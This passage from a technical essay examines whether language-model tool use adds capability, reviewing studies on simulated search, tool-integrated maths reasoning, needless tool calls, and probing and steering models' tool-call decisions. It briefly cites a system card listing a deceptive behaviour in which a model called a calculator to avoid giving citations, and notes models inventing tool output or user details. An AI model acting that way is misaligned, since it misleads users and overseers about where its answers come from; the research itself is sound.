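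A model can evidently learn how to search from predicted results. It has to learn when to write a query, how to use a good document and how to cope with a bad one, and it can learn all of this without documents from the web. But the simulator got the correct answers from the datasets and its style from real search results, so it used more than its own knowledge. The documents were also outside information to the model in training, because another model had written them with access to an answer that the model in training didn't have.

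ZeroSearch then used Google for every test. If a simulator had taken Google's place, with no answer in the prompt, the system could have drawn only on what its two models had learned in training. It might have done well on old facts, but it could not have found out yesterday's football scores. A simulation can therefore help a model learn to use a tool, but finding something out with the tool requires a source whose output depends on the fact in question.

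### Results the model could have worked out

This account fits a calculator less well, because a calculator's output contains no information about the state of the world. The numbers in the question are enough to determine that 400 / 1,400 is 0.2857, and a model might get this right without the tool. If the model invents a calculator result and the number is correct, the user is no worse off in that case.

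If the user changes 1,400 to 1,409, a working calculator returns the new quotient, but an invented result changes correctly only if the model does the arithmetic correctly. A model that gets each digit of a 20-digit product right with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, would get the whole product right about 82% of the time. Here the tool supplies computation rather than new facts, and how much it adds depends on how well the model can calculate.

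A model can also make a real tool call for some reason other than getting the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours found in an earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. The label suggests that the model called the calculator to avoid citations rather than to get a number. A log showing that a tool ran therefore doesn't establish that the answer depends on its result.

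### Information from the user

Someone may object that none of this is special to tools. In an ordinary chat, a model can ask which room the user means, and the reply supplies a fact the model could not have predicted. Users also act on what they read, and someone who deletes a file on a chatbot's instructions loses it just as if a harness had run the command.

The objection is correct, and the theory supports it. Ortega and colleagues treat the tokens a language model generates as interventions and the tokens a user types as observations, with no tool involved. Their paper opens with an imagined chat in which a fast-food assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos. The assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. The assistant received outside information from the customer, but still treated its own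 earlier statement as evidence against the correction.

Execution and feedback therefore add interaction. Tools are one form of it, and conversation is another. A harness can run hundreds of commands without a person reading any of them, unless the developer requires approval. A program also usually gives an exact answer to an exact query. A user may be slow, vague or mistaken, but can also supply information that no tool records, such as which of two rooms they meant.

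The objection doesn't show that tool use is just next-token prediction plus output parsing, because that description leaves out the user as well as the tool. A model can also invent information the user should have provided. The student model that Kong and colleagues trained, for instance, looked up an example user ID instead of waiting for the customer's.

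## What tools add to what the system can do

Tools that report on the world or change it plainly add to what the system can do, so the ability claim, that tools add nothing, is false for them. A Python interpreter is a harder case because its output usually follows from the program and its input, so a model could in principle work out the same result in text. If a system still solves more problems with an interpreter, the interpreter must add something besides facts.

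Early comparisons often couldn't separate the benefit of access to information from other causes of a higher score. GeneGPT (2023), for example, far outscored models without access to its genetics databases. But the answers were in those databases, so the result mainly showed the value of access to the right source.

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) offered two proofs that tools extend what a system can do. They then tested the idea on mathematics problems, using a Python interpreter as the tool.

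### Three kinds of support

The proofs are about sets of transcripts. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a system produces the transcript y, including any tool results, when it receives the problem x. Lin and Xu use three definitions:

- The support contains every transcript the system could produce at all: supp(p) = {y : p(y | x) > 0}.
- The empirical support leaves out transcripts that are too rare to matter. For a threshold ε, it is supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε}.
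- The feasible support contains strategies instead of transcripts. Two transcripts share a strategy if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if some transcript that carries it out has a probability above zero and costs at most B tokens. The cost includes the prompt, the model's output and all tool input and output.

Lin and Xu start from a theorem by Wu and colleagues about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If a model gives a correct transcript zero probability, training will never sample it and so can never reward it. The trained model can therefore produce only transcripts that the original model could already produce, a limit that Wu and colleagues call the "invisible leash". Lin and Xu argue that tools let a model exceed this limit.

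A language model's support, meaning the set of strings it has a nonzero chance of producing, excludes almost nothing. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, and a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model that samples from its full distribution can therefore produce any finite string, including every correct solution. A string has zero probability only when software removes tokens, as constrained decoding does, or when the computer rounds a tiny number down to zero.

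A text-only model already gives every possible transcript some probability, so a tool can't enlarge the set of transcripts that could occur. A deterministic tool shrinks it. In a text-only run, any number might follow the command `wc -l notes.txt`. When a harness runs the command, only the true count can follow, so transcripts with a false count become impossible. Lin and Xu conclude that tools enlarge this full set too, but their argument works only for transcripts whose probability is above a threshold.

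### Guessing a random answer

The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box from cryptography. For each new input, the oracle picks one of the 2ᵐ possible strings of m bits at random, and returns the same string if that input is repeated. Solving the problem requires the oracle's answer to x. A system that can call the oracle can get this answer, but a text-only model has to guess.

No guessing strategy helps. If the model gives the possible answers probabilities g₁, g₂, and so on, its average chance of being right is

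Σᵢ gᵢ × 2⁻ᵐ = 2⁻ᵐ,

because the probabilities add up to one. Lin and Xu assume that both systems contain the same model. For a transcript y\* with the correct answer, the two probabilities are then related by

q(y\* | x) = p(y\* | x) × 2⁻ᵐ,

where p is the system with the tool and q is the text-only model. Any threshold between these values puts y\* in one empirical support and not in the other. The table assumes that the system with the tool succeeds half the time.

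| Length of the answer | Success rate with the tool | Success rate in text only | Chance of at least one success in 256 text-only attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.03 | Over 99.9% |
| 20 bits | 0.5 | 0.0000005 | About 0.01% |
| 256 bits | 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | Practically zero |

With a threshold of 0.01, both systems have the 4-bit answer in their empirical support. Only the longer answers separate them.

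The theorem also states that the text-only model's empirical support lies inside that of the system with the tool. This can fail when the text-only model confidently invents a particular wrong answer, because that false transcript is in the model's empirical support but the harness makes it impossible. The statement is true if both supports include only transcripts with correct tool results, which are the ones that matter for ability.

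A more serious limitation is that a random oracle has no algorithm, and a model can get its answers only by querying it. The proof therefore covers the same kind of case as a file the model hasn't read. Real cryptographic hash functions have published algorithms, so a text-only model could try to work through one. Yet in a blog post about the work, Lin and Xu (2025) use a hash function in place of the random oracle and write that a text-only model can only guess the output. SHA-256, for example, takes roughly 2,300 simple operations on 32-bit numbers for a short message. A model that wrote them all out, and got each one right with a probability of 0.999, would get the whole hash right about one time in ten.

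However, writing out the steps at 50 tokens per operation would take 115,000 tokens. The practical value of a tool that only computes depends on how much text the model would have to generate without it.

### A loop of ten million steps

Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number from 1 to 10 million. A Python loop for this takes a few dozen tokens, and raising the limit to 100 million adds one digit. A model working in prose would have to write out every check, which at ten tokens each would take 100 million tokens. Lin and Xu allowed their models 16,384 tokens per response, enough for about 1,600 checks. They make the same comparison for solving linear equations, computing Fibonacci numbers and searching a graph.

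From this they derive a theorem that the feasible support is strictly larger with a tool. As published, the theorem is that a single problem size n_B exists for which this holds under every budget B. This is wrong, because a large enough budget makes any given size feasible in text too. For example, 200 million tokens is enough to write out 10 million checks without the tool. The proof fixes the budget first and then picks a problem large enough to exceed it, so it supports the slightly different statement that for every budget, there is a problem size at which the tool makes a strategy feasible that wasn't feasible in text.

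Writing a program saves tokens only if it can read the numbers from a file or generate them from a short rule, and if it prints only a short result. A system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, for example, has a million coefficients. If they are all in the prompt, they use up the token budget with or without Python.

The theorem is also about strategies rather than answers. A loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to 10 million takes 10 million steps, which isn't feasible in text, but a model that knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. Showing that a problem is out of reach requires ruling out every short strategy for it, which is usually much harder. It also requires excluding a transcript in which the model writes the loop and makes up its output, since that transcript is short and has a positive probability.

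Finally, the budget includes tokens but not the tool's own computation, so a program that needed a thousand years to finish would be feasible by this definition. In the 10-million-step example, the processor still has to run every step.

Counting the computation wouldn't help the text-only model, though. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. If each pass through the loop takes 100 operations, the whole loop takes 1 billion, less than the model needs for a single token.

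A defender of the deflationary claim can accept both theorems once they are corrected. Both theorems keep the model the same and change what is around it, so any gain belongs to the system. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes how such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each model call is still next-token prediction. But accepting this means giving up the ability claim, because that claim is about the system.

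### Universal computation

A system is computationally universal if it can run any program that any computer can run, given unlimited memory and time. A model with a fixed context window can't do this alone. It has only finitely many possible contexts, so if it always emits the most probable token, a long enough run must repeat itself.

Schuurmans removed this limit in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) by adding an external memory. A simple program inserted stored values into the prompt and used regular expressions to turn the model's output into memory updates. With this memory and a suitable set of prompts, Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, could simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, without any change to its weights. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes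 symbols on an endless tape. This setup is close to tool use, with the memory as the tool.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini then removed the need for external memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). They extended the usual decoding procedure so that the context window moves along a sequence while the model adds new tokens to its end. The sequence can grow without limit and replaces the external memory. This corresponds to a Lag system, a simple model of computation long known to be universal. The paper shows that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly with a single system prompt and decoding that always chose the most probable token.

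With this kind of decoding and unlimited time, a model can therefore carry out any calculation that a Python interpreter can. This result would support the ability claim if that claim were only about which functions a system can compute in principle. But it also weakens the deflationary use of "only", because if repeated next-token prediction can run any program, describing a system as only next-token prediction puts no limit on what it can compute.

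Universality doesn't guarantee that the calculation is practical. A Lag system works through its memory in order, so to return to one place it must pass over everything in between, running the model at each step. A loop that takes Python a second could require more tokens than anyone would pay for. Universality also doesn't give the model access to facts that don't follow from the input, such as a random oracle's answers. And the construction works because its designers checked a fixed set of rules, whereas a model that reasons in ordinary prose can make a mistake at any step. Experiments are needed to measure how much a tool helps under a realistic budget.

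### Mathematics with and without Python

Lin and Xu gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, access to Python and trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 especially difficult olympiad problems.

The experiment measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1/256 and k = 256, that is 63%. Pass@256 therefore roughly measures the share of problems the system can solve with a probability of at least about 1/256 per attempt, which connects the experiment to empirical support.

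| Test | With Python, one attempt | Text only, one attempt | With Python, 256 attempts | Text only, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

On Omni-MATH-512, the model with Python did as well in eight attempts (68.7%) as the text-only model did in 256. With 256 attempts each, the model with Python solved about 79 of the 512 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model failed to solve, while the text-only model solved about nine (1.8%) that the model with Python failed to solve. The AIME results at 256 attempts are weaker evidence because the gaps are only two and three problems.

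The text-only model in this comparison was Qwen3-8B as released, without the extra reinforcement learning that the model with Python received. Lin and Xu did train a text-only version by the same method, but they reported its accuracy during training and on AIME 2025, without a pass@k curve. Some of the gain attributed to Python may therefore come from extra practice at mathematics, especially when the model has only one attempt.

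Earlier work by Yue and colleagues, which Lin and Xu cite, partly answers this objection. They found that text-only reinforcement learning tends to improve the first attempt, but the original model catches up and overtakes the trained one when both have many attempts. If the same is true here, the original model was the stronger text-only comparison at 256 attempts. But that is an inference from other experiments, and only the missing curve could confirm it. The limit of 16,384 tokens may also have cut off some text-only solutions that would have succeeded with a higher limit.

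Lin and Xu tested whether Python helps only with calculation by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 to 5 for how directly an algorithm could solve it. Python's gain was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but it was still about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts on the least algorithmic ones, those rated 2.5 or lower.

One of their examples shows how a program can help with a problem that isn't obviously computational. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and fits in a circle of radius a + b. The question is how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, make this possible. The model first reduced the geometry to the equation

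m arcsin(x/2) + n arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

After this reduction, which took insight, it wrote a program to check each of the 10,000 pairs for a solution to this equation, and got 940.

In another example, the model proposed √3 as the likely value of an unknown constant, used Python to find the roots of several polynomials, and then returned to algebra. Experiments like this can lead to a correct answer without a proof. Since the benchmark grades only the final answer, part of the gain on abstract problems could come from better-informed guesses.

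More tool calls don't necessarily make a system more capable. When Lin and Xu changed the training to favour early use of code, the first call moved from around the 4,000th token to around the 1,000th. The average number of code runs per AIME 2025 problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed about the same.

Tools also save fewer tokens on competition problems than in a loop of 10 million steps, because competition problems are written for people without computers and usually have a solution that fits on a few pages. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 30 examples with hints inserted to use Python at the right moments. The model used about 30% fewer tokens, while its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks stayed almost the same (77.8%, compared with 77.5% for the text-only original). Without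 such training, models often worked through a calculation in prose before running it, or checked Python's arithmetic by hand afterwards.

### Current models with and without tools

More recent comparisons test the same trained model with and without tools. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports results for Claude Fable 5.1 on three tests with images or documents. With tools, the model could run code on the files and crop images. Both conditions used the maximum reasoning effort.

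| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chartography: reading specialised charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD: writing code for a 3D part from pictures of it | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf: working with long professional documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

The BenchCAD score measures how much the generated shape overlaps with the correct one, with 1 being a perfect match. None of these tests required facts from outside the files. On Chartography, the model could use code to enlarge and analyse a chart. On BenchCAD, Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to tools that let the model inspect intermediate versions of its work.

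Tools raised Fable 5's score on GDP.pdf from 82.7% to 87.1%, but made no real difference to the score of the later Fable 5.1. How much a tool adds therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

Tools raise scores less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. According to figures R&D World (2026) collected in June, tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.4% to 52.2%, Claude Opus 4.8's from 49.8% to 57.9%, and Claude Mythos 5's from 59.0% to 64.5%. The better a model did without tools, the less it gained from them, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

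Tools can supply facts as well as computation on this exam. The tools Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 for the test included web search and code execution. Because a search could also find the exam's answers, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if a review confirmed that the model had found it on such a site.

### When a tool call changes nothing

A higher score with tools doesn't mean that every call contributed to it. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to name the material of a glove in a photograph. Before answering, the agent writes a Python program that loads the photograph and displays it again, without cropping or enlarging anything. A model without tools gives the right answer at the first attempt.

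Guo and colleagues studied two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to edit images and do calculations. They compared each agent with two alternatives: the same agent with a prompt that forbade code, and a text-only model trained on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, in which another model had rewritten the tool calls as ordinary reasoning. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one alternative. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

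The next table covers only the problems on which an agent called a tool. It compares the agent's answers with the ones it gave when the prompt forbade code.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right both with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Wrong only with tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Tool use corrected about as many wrong answers as it introduced. Guo and colleagues also edited finished transcripts before the agent gave its final answer. When they blanked out the tool results but kept the calls, DeepEyesV2's score on a chart benchmark fell only from 88.1% to 87.1%. When they kept the results but removed the calls, it fell to 80.2%. DeepEyesV2's code seems to have mattered more than the results of running it. Neither change made much difference to Thyme's score on that benchmark.

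These results show that an agent can learn to make tool calls that add very little. They don't show that tools are useless, and Guo and colleagues don't claim this. Some of the overlap would appear between any two models of similar strength, and a problem had two chances to count because there were two alternatives. DeepEyesV2 is also far weaker than Fable 5.1, and it could answer most of the questions just by looking at the image.

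*ToolLibGen* (2025) reports that on text problems, a code interpreter alone didn't always improve on step-by-step reasoning in words. Tools helped when they contained a useful method for the problem, and irrelevant tools could hinder the reasoning.

Offering a model a tool can lower its score. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Python to Qwen3 models they hadn't trained to use it, and tested them on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. The models almost never called the tool, so faulty code can't explain the drop, and being told about Python was evidently enough to disturb their reasoning.

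Training can fix this. After full training with example transcripts and reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues' two models reached 96.7% and 99.2% on AIME 2025. But an early stage that used only transcripts with Python lowered the smaller model's accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model kept writing programs and inventing their output, and 44% of its responses ran out of tokens. Mixing text-only examples into the training raised its accuracy to 49.0%.

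This kind of damage can make a tool look more useful than it is. After the Python-only stage, the smaller model scored 53.5% with Python and 34.1% without it, an apparent gain of 19 points. Yet the original model had scored 54.3% with no tool. A fair test therefore needs to compare the tool-using model with the best possible text-only model, not just with itself without tools. Anthropic trains Claude with tools too, but its Chartography results show no such decline. Fable 5.1 scored higher without tools than any earlier Claude model, and giving it tools doubled its score.

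## Whether the model decides to call a tool

The models DeepEyesV2 and Thyme often called tools they didn't need, so a tool's usefulness can't be the only thing that makes a model call it. Bölük argues in *The Minutiae of Tool-calling* that nothing in the model amounts to choosing a tool. OpenAI's function-calling guide, by contrast, says a model "may decide" to call one.

Even if a model only predicts tokens, one of those predictions could be its decision whether to call a tool. When a Qwen3 model replies without reasoning first, it calls a tool immediately if its first token is the one that opens a tool call, and otherwise starts an ordinary answer. The computation that makes that token likely after some requests and unlikely after others might count as a decision.

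A model passes a modest test for deciding to call a tool if some internal state tracks the need for a tool before the call, and researchers can change the model's behaviour by altering that state.

### Reading the need for a tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* looked for an internal state that tracks whether the model needs a tool. The researchers built 18 task environments, three of which require three dependent steps. Some tasks test calculation, from 20 + 20 to products of numbers in the billions and beyond. Others test knowledge, from the capital of France to facts about invented organisations, or the ability to follow a procedure, such as predicting a program's output. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion.

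On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls, although it could solve about three quarters of the benchmark's easy tasks without a tool. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls but could solve only 37% of the easy tasks unaided, so many of its calls were probably useful.

To label the tasks, the researchers had each model answer without tools and counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. The same task could therefore need a tool for one model but not another.

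They then tried to predict these labels from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. They took the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. For Qwen3-4B, that meant 37 lists of 2,560 numbers, or 94,720 in total. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

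p(tool needed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h contains the hidden states, w contains the probe's weights, and b is a constant. Training the probe on 900 labelled tasks set w and b and left the language model unchanged.

The researchers tested the probes on 2,250 new tasks and measured their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their AUROC ranged from 0.89, for the smallest model, to 0.96.

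Asking a model, before it acts, to reason about whether it needs a tool can make it much less accurate. With this instruction, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model described calling a tool but never produced a valid call for the harness to run, and its total number of calls fell from 4,377 to zero.

### Using the probe to control calls

The researchers also used the probe to influence the models. If the probe's probability was below a threshold, a program started the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it started the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continued from that sentence and could still do the opposite. With a threshold of 0.5, the number of tool calls fell by 38% on average, and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

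Results varied widely around the average. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe's reading hardly mattered. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 adds the sentence about solving the task directly to many more prompts, but accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%, and calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804. The model had made 4,377 calls without an added sentence, and adding either one seems to have helped it.

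Even where the probe's reading did matter, a separate program read the hidden state and added a hint to the output, without changing the state itself. This shows that the program could use the information, but not that the model uses it without the hint.

The probe may also be detecting something simpler than the need for a tool, such as how difficult a question looks. A trillion-scale multiplication, for example, contains long numbers, which make it look hard regardless of how good the model is at arithmetic. The probe did distinguish tasks within each difficulty level, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96, so it wasn't just detecting the level. But each level mixed 15 kinds of single-step task, and the probe could have learned which kinds a model usually fails.

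As a check, the researchers trained another probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, Qwen3-4B answered 82.2% of tasks correctly with this probe and 84.8% with the original. Training on labels for whether a task needs a tool therefore helped a little, but the researchers don't claim that the original probe doesn't rely on surface cues. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.95 to between 0.67 and 0.80 when they applied it to six sets of real questions without retraining.

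In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a control on a related problem, predicting which tool a request needs. A sentence encoder, a separate model that converts text into numbers, predicted the tool from the request alone about as well as a method that read the language model's hidden state. Information may therefore be in a hidden state simply because it was in the prompt.

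### Changing the state

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), probes can identify correlations, while activation patching can support causal claims. Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the second prompt again but replace the hidden state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the first run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the copied state was enough to cause that shift.

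*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* applied this method to pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The researchers kept only pairs where Qwen3-8B's first token opened a tool call when the verb was "write" and began an ordinary answer when it was "discuss". They then copied the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at layer 24 of 36, from the "write" run into the "discuss" run. With this change, the model opened a tool call on every held-out "discuss" request.

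Next, they averaged the difference between the two states over 300 pairs to get the tool-call vector, a list of numbers they could add to a hidden state or subtract from it. The table shows how often each change reversed what Qwen3-8B would otherwise have done.

| Requests | Adding the vector started a call | Subtracting it prevented a call |
|---|---|---|
| New coding requests of the same kind | 100% | 100% |
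| Web searches, database queries and emails | 100% | 100% |
| Long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests without an action verb | Not tested | 93.1% |

For the searches, queries and emails, the researchers adjusted the vector's length but kept its direction. In the customer-service conversations, a random vector of the same length started no calls and prevented 1.5%. The effect therefore doesn't come just from disturbing the model, and it isn't specific to coding or to the verbs in the original pairs.

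The same experiments help explain why a model might overuse tools. With the full prompt and a neutral request, the average probability of opening a call was 0.85. Removing the prompt's instructions for writing a call brought it almost to zero. With only those instructions, the probability was close to 1, even for requests to discuss something. The instructions seem to make calling the default, and a request to discuss or explain suppresses it. Switching off the five internal features that contributed most to this suppression made the model open a call on 25.5% of the requests that had previously produced none, with their wording unchanged.

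This meets the causal half of the test. But the vector came from the difference between asking the model to "write" and asking it to "discuss", so the experiment doesn't show that the vector tracks whether the model needs a tool. A model that can write a short function without a tool may still call one when told to write it.

### Whether need controls the call

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared whether models needed a tool with whether they called it. They ran four Qwen3 and Llama models ten times on each question without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool. Need and behaviour didn't match in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases on arithmetic and 30.8% to 41.8% on factual questions.

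Unnecessary calls are common, but they aren't always the main error. Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and missed a necessary one on only 3.5%. On the factual questions, it missed necessary calls more often (17.9%) than it made unnecessary ones (13.2%). Llama-3.2-3B missed a necessary calculator call on 39.0% of the arithmetic problems.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, so the angle between them shows whether the model represents need and action in the same way. The directions partly agreed in some middle layers, but they were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its first output token. In most mismatches, the need probe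 was right but the model did the opposite.

Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong, because the researchers trained the probe on labels they got by testing the model. The probe shows that the hidden state contained enough information to predict failure, but the model may not have drawn that conclusion itself. Even so, using the need probe to force or block the token that opens a call reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatch on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%.

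Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found some evidence that whether a model needs a tool is connected to whether it calls one. They ranked questions by how likely a model was to start a tool call, then took the difference between the average hidden states for the top and bottom groups. Adding twice this difference to the model's hidden states raised the call rate to 100% in four of five open models and to 82% in the fifth, Qwen3-4B. Subtracting it reduced the rate to zero in all five.

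Without the change, Qwen3-4B was about equally unlikely to search on questions about famous and obscure subjects. With it, the new searches were concentrated on obscure subjects, which the model was less likely to know about. On 200 questions about especially obscure subjects, accuracy rose from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. The model evidently had some information related to whether it needed to search, and this affected its behaviour once its general tendency to call was stronger.

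A further experiment suggests that no single direction contains the whole decision. Chen and colleagues gave every question the same value along their direction and then varied that value. The call rate of one of Google's Gemma models rose from 1% to 100%, but Qwen3-4B's rose only from 1% to 16%. They suggest that this method erases differences between questions, whereas adding the direction preserves them. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the direction that controlled calls best was nearly at right angles to the model's own states when it called a tool. A direction can therefore control calls effectively without being how the model represents an intention to call.

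### When models say they need no tool

The mismatch also appears in larger models' behaviour. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models, including proprietary ones, on tasks such as translation and summarisation that they judged a model could do without tools. They asked the model to list the tools it needed in one condition, and let it do the task with tools available in the other. The table shows how often the models correctly listed or used no tools.

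| Model | Said it needed no tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 44.7% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 8.0% | 45.5% |

GPT-5.5 called a tool in about two thirds of these tasks, although it had listed none for about two thirds of them. Qwen3-235B nearly always listed a tool but often did the task without one. Li and colleagues built the tasks around tools that do what a model can do alone, so calling one may waste time without making the answer wrong. The results show that a model's statement about its need for tools doesn't reliably predict whether it will call one, though they don't show what happened inside the models.

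### Choosing between tools

A model that calls a tool must also choose which one. Wu and colleagues studied this choice with 15 invented tools and eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states from a few requests that needed it. To switch a call from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two tools' averages to the hidden state for a new request. The models then named the second tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% without the change.

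At the last layer, adding the difference may only raise the score of the first token of the tool's name, which the model is about to write. The results at that layer fit this explanation, because the method couldn't switch a call from `get_weather` to `get_news`, two names that start with the same token.

Wu and colleagues therefore removed the parts of the added difference that directly raise the scores of the tools' names. Almost no switches remained at the last layer, but 92% to 100% survived in the middle layers of the three models they examined in depth. In those middle layers, the state affects the choice of tool before that choice has become a preference for a particular word. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a tool choice is only the text of the call.

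The control is far from complete. With real tools and reworded requests, the method switched the model to the chosen tool in only 31% to 53% of trials. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the switched calls were right, and most were wrong for the user by design.

### Accepting what the tool returns

Choosing a tool is different from judging its answer. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents a tool that predicts the subject of a research paper from its text and citation links. The tool was a graph neural network, a model that learns from connections between items. It returned a subject and a confidence score, and the agents could request a separate score meant to flag likely mistakes.

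An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B used a tool that predicts a paper's subject. The agent gave the same answer as the tool 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on the group of papers, although the tool's accuracy was as low as 30% on some papers. In 83% of cases the agent made exactly one call, so it read the predicted subject without checking for signs of a mistake. A less capable model, with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed with the tool only about 60% of the time.

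Wang and Vemuri call this blind deference. Deferring was still more accurate on average than the agent's own judgment. The agent without any tool was right on 16% to 42% of papers, compared with 30% to 71% for the tool. For papers whose citation links mostly led to others on the same subject, a separate agent that could look up the linked papers' subjects was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the graph network. The deferring agent didn't have this lookup tool.

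The prompt told the agents to consult their tools, so this experiment measures how they used the results, not whether they chose to call a tool. It also tested only one family of older models. Still, an agent can pass a test of choosing to call a tool while showing almost no judgment about the result.

### What kind of decision this is

A thermostat would pass the modest test of having a state that tracks a need and controls an action. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools, and bending it by hand turns on the heating. Few people would say the thermostat wants the room to be warm, so passing the test doesn't show that a system has intentions.

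Engineers often use "decide" in a weaker sense. When they say that a chess program decides on a move, they mean that its internal processing selects one of several possible actions in response to the situation. Qwen3-8B decides whether to call a tool in this sense, because the state that controls the call forms before the first output token, works across different tools and requests, and responds to what the user asks. Bölük is right that no separate part of the model makes the decision outside the token loop, but the decision can be part of how the model computes the next token.

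The evidence that models decide based on whether they need a tool is weaker. Probes can detect information about need, and other experiments can control whether a model calls a tool, but the information that probes detect is often not what controls the calls.

The causal experiments also used open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't edit the hidden states of closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism exists there. The tool-call vector came from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, and Chen and colleagues had to bypass the reasoning of models that normally reason first. Many current agents write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before a call, so their decision may develop over many steps and depend partly on the text they have already written.

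## Which system uses the tool, and whether the word "just" is justified

If a decision to call a tool can develop over hundreds of tokens of reasoning, we can't attribute it to the weights alone. This complicates the claim that describing a system in terms of tokens explains its behaviour, because people disagree about which system they are describing.

### The weights, the sampling loop or the whole system

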